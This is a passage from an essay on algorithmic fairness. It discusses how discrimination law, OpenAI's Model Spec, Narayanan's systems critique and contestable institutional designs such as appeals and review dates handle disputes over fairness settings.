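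Recent changes make it harder to treat the law as a settled answer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Department of Justice removed such rules from its regulations for organisations it funds. California and Illinois have moved the other way. Under California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

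An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue. But someone who built a hiring tool to satisfy "the law" in 2024 would have seen federal agencies lose interest in its effects on different groups while Illinois became stricter about them, even if the tool and its error rates stayed the same. A parameter setting based on a law has authority for as long as that law lasts, but lawmakers are having the same dispute about fairness as everyone else.

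Discrimination law also doesn't settle much of what designers have to decide. It doesn't provide a value of ε or a weight for urgency in allocating lungs, and it offers only indirect guidance on choosing between measures of error. Green reports that the law would generally bar reformers from giving up equally reliable predictions to satisfy some other measure, which protects one side of the COMPAS dispute without justifying that side's position.

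### A company that sets values in words

Companies that build general-purpose AI models have to make value judgements about a much wider range of situations than a lender does. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions will not cover every situation.

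The Spec expresses these values in words and lets different people change different rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Most rules are defaults. For example, the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't take a side just because it guesses the user would like that. A few rules are fixed for everyone. The update kept the "red-line principles" from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), against using its models for severe harms such as mass violence.

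The level of a rule is therefore a parameter too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling and reporting side effects from the highest level, which only OpenAI can change, to one that users can override.

A verbal instruction to act with care can apply to cases that nobody at OpenAI foresaw, while a formula applies only to what its variables describe. Dworkin's example of the parent and children helps to explain this advantage. But it is much harder to show that a model has broken such an instruction. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases.

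Suppose a user asks for help with an angry email. The Spec allows the model to point out, "when appropriate", that the user may regret sending it, but not to treat its own prediction of the user's later view as the user's decision. If 1,000 people make such a request, the model will raise the point with some number of them, perhaps 50 or 600. Training produces that number without anyone writing it down, though researchers could measure it. Putting the rule in words therefore only postpones the setting to a stage that the public can't easily see. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the effective setting may differ from the published text for that reason too.

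*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions from several sources and not to pursue the good of humanity as the models see it. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave many choices to users, but OpenAI still decides which choices users get.

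OpenAI has also surveyed the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Spec, and that the company made changes where they did not. The prompts covered principles that OpenAI considered open to dispute, including "Uphold fairness". With the latest update, the company again invited people to say where they disagree. Such surveys can reveal objections that staff had missed, but the company chooses which ones to act on, so the respondents' role is advisory.

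### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

All these procedures assume that there is a parameter to set. Narayanan argues that calling an algorithm fair or unfair is a category error, because only a whole system can treat people fairly or unfairly. On his view, that system includes the organisation, its staff, its appeals process and the society around it, and a model's error rates are only loosely connected to what the system does to people.

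He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit, using scores that defendants could hardly challenge. Someone could object to both practices on behalf of every defendant, regardless of race. The dispute over error rates made these objections easy to overlook.

His hiring example is even less favourable to fairness formulas. Some companies screen applicants with automated video interviews or games such as inflating a virtual balloon. Journalists found that one video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that scored people at random could have equal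 error rates for every group. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, so they mainly burden poorer applicants, and a formula that compares groups within one company's applicant pool can't detect this.

A model's effect on racial disparities can depend on the people who use it. When Kentucky courts introduced risk scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this was because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been.

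*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) gives the standard account of such mistakes. It argues that computer scientists simplify a problem by leaving out its social context, and that this context often matters most for fairness. The table illustrates the paper's five "traps" with cases from earlier sections and from Kentucky.

| Trap | The error | An illustration |
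|---|---|---|
| Framing | Studying the model without the system around it | Checking whom a welfare model flags but not what investigators then do |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not suit | Training on past investigations, then scoring every applicant |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole meaning of a disputed idea | Calling a lender fair because one gap is below 5 points |
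| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people change their behaviour in response | Assuming that all judges will use a risk score in the same way |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution is technical | Improving a fraud model when the city could be helping people to claim benefits |

Narayanan adds that formulas can hide political choices. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery reached less than half as large a share of Black residents as of White residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Correcting the disparity would mean deciding how much of a country's history of segregation a retailer must make up for, and almost any answer will fit some definition of fairness. A researcher who picks a definition and calls the result "unbiased" has taken a political position, perhaps without noticing.

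### Judging the institution instead

Green proposes that reformers stop looking for a fair decision rule and ask what would reduce injustice around the decision. He recommends reducing both the social inequalities that make groups look different when the decision is made and the harm to people whom the decision goes against. He argues that this approach "escapes" the impossibility results, because those results concern isolated decisions.

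The theorems still apply to any predictions the institution keeps making, but Green's strategies can make them matter less. In the worked example with 80% precision, groups with base rates of 50% and 20% had false positive rates of 20% and 5%. If better housing and treatment programmes cut the first group's base rate to 30%, and the model's precision and true positive rate stayed the same, that group's false positive rate would fall to 8.6%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 3.6 without any fairness constraint. If people flagged by the model were sent a text message about their court date instead of being jailed, even the original gap would do little harm.

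However, a court has to decide about today's defendants before any housing programme has had time to work. Substantive equality is also a conception of fairness that many people reject, including the officials who wrote the 2025 order on disparate impact. Moving the argument from the model to the institution improves the argument by including more of what people care about, but they will still disagree.

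### Hidden settings and checkable standards

Defenders of formulas can reply that an institution that doesn't write down a setting still uses one. When Amsterdam stopped its model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, with biases that the city had measured only because it was testing the model. A judge who detains some defendants and releases others is applying some threshold, even if it varies with the judge's mood. Narayanan accepts a version of this argument, writing that traditional bureaucracies leave their values mixed up with their policies, while algorithmic ones have to make their values explicit. He wants them to do so in a form the public can read.

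The reply works only if the institution should be making the decision at all. A court that stopped detaining people on the basis of predicted crime would have no threshold to set. But stating the threshold exactly can also support ending the practice. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People considered even short periods in jail so harmful that, according to the two scholars, no existing tool can identify anyone risky enough to detain. Under the formula F/(F + M), if a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a missed crime, the threshold is 90%. If no defendant's estimated risk is above 60%, a court following the rule would detain nobody.

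Institutions also need standards that outsiders can check. An official accused of running an unjust system can always answer that it is fair on the whole, but a gap of 21 points in false positive rates is hard to deny. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several improvements, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased recruiting tool and changes to a British police force's risk model. In the textbook he co-wrote, he argues that the formulas can serve as diagnostics but never as constraints. On this view, a large gap is a reason to investigate the institution, but a small gap is little evidence that the institution is fair.

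That rule is sensible for outside critics but harder for a designer to follow. Once a city knows that a gap will trigger an inquiry, it has an incentive to keep the gap small, and the diagnostic starts to act as a constraint. The hiring vendors' bias audits show the risk, since their tools may pass a precise test of the wrong thing. The best protection is probably to check more than one thing, starting with whether the tool works.

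People may also be unable to state their values in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank values in the abstract, because how much they care about one value depends on what they would have to give up for it in each case. The member of the food charity's staff who wrote one rule and chose by another is an example. Lindblom's argument is a reason not to treat the weights people give as final. It is compatible with showing them what several weights would do and letting them revise their answers, as the food charity's participants could.

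### Designs that keep the dispute open

If people continue to disagree, an institution can choose a provisional setting and make it easy to challenge. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that mathematics cannot settle what vague aims such as safety require, and that developers should therefore give affected people ways to object throughout a system's development and use. They value this deliberation for its own sake as well as for improving the specification. In Fish and Stark's *reflexive design*, modellers examine their own assumptions about a value while building the model and make sure that other people can contest the result.

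Imagine a city that uses a model to select benefit claims for checking. It could build in the following:

- Published reasons. The city explains why it equalised one measure, which alternatives it rejected and what the best objection was.
- A review date. The setting expires after a year unless the elected council renews it, much as the emergency change to the lung score will expire without a vote of the board.
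- Several measures. The city constrains one gap but reports four, and has to hold a public hearing if any ratio between groups goes above 1.25.
- Appeals. Anyone the model flags can ask a person with the power to reverse the decision to look again, and the city publishes the results by group.

Each of these requires further settings, such as the figure of 1.25. A rule that changes every year also treats similar people differently depending on when they apply. Appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that led the city to automate. Narayanan observes that vendors often sell a tool as fully automatic and then, when it makes mistakes, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. He thinks the lack of an appeals process has caused some of the worst harms, as in the Dutch scandal over welfare fraud accusations, which brought down the government in 2021.

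There is limited evidence that these designs work. The clearest evidence is for reporting several measures. After correcting for bias by nationality, Amsterdam found a new bias against women in its pilot only because it also checked gender. There is little direct evidence for publishing reasons or setting review dates.

The nearest thing to a test of appeals is a laboratory study, Lee, Jain and colleagues' *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). In it, 71 people in 23 groups used a fair-division algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. They rated the result three times: when they first saw it, after an explanation of the method and everyone's preferences, and after a chance to change the allocation together. After the explanation, some people were reassured to learn that others had wanted different items, while some discovered that they had done worse than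 the rest. Being able to change the result made it seem fairer to all the groups, although only 22% of them changed anything.

The order of the stages was the same for everyone, so part of the improvement may have come from talking to the group or from having more time. The participants were also dividing snacks, and the results may not carry over to welfare payments. Some participants found it hard to argue with the algorithm's numbers. In one group, a person wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both were happy to do so. A third person then pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score, which made the receiver uncomfortable, and the group left the allocation as it was.

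Most groups felt better without changing anything. They may have checked the result and found no better one, as many participants said, or having a right to object may make people accept a bad decision. A city can tell which only by looking at outcomes as well as satisfaction. If 200 of 1,000 flagged people appeal and 60 win, the city knows that at least 60 flags were wrong. To learn about the 800 who didn't appeal, it would have to recheck a random sample of their cases too.
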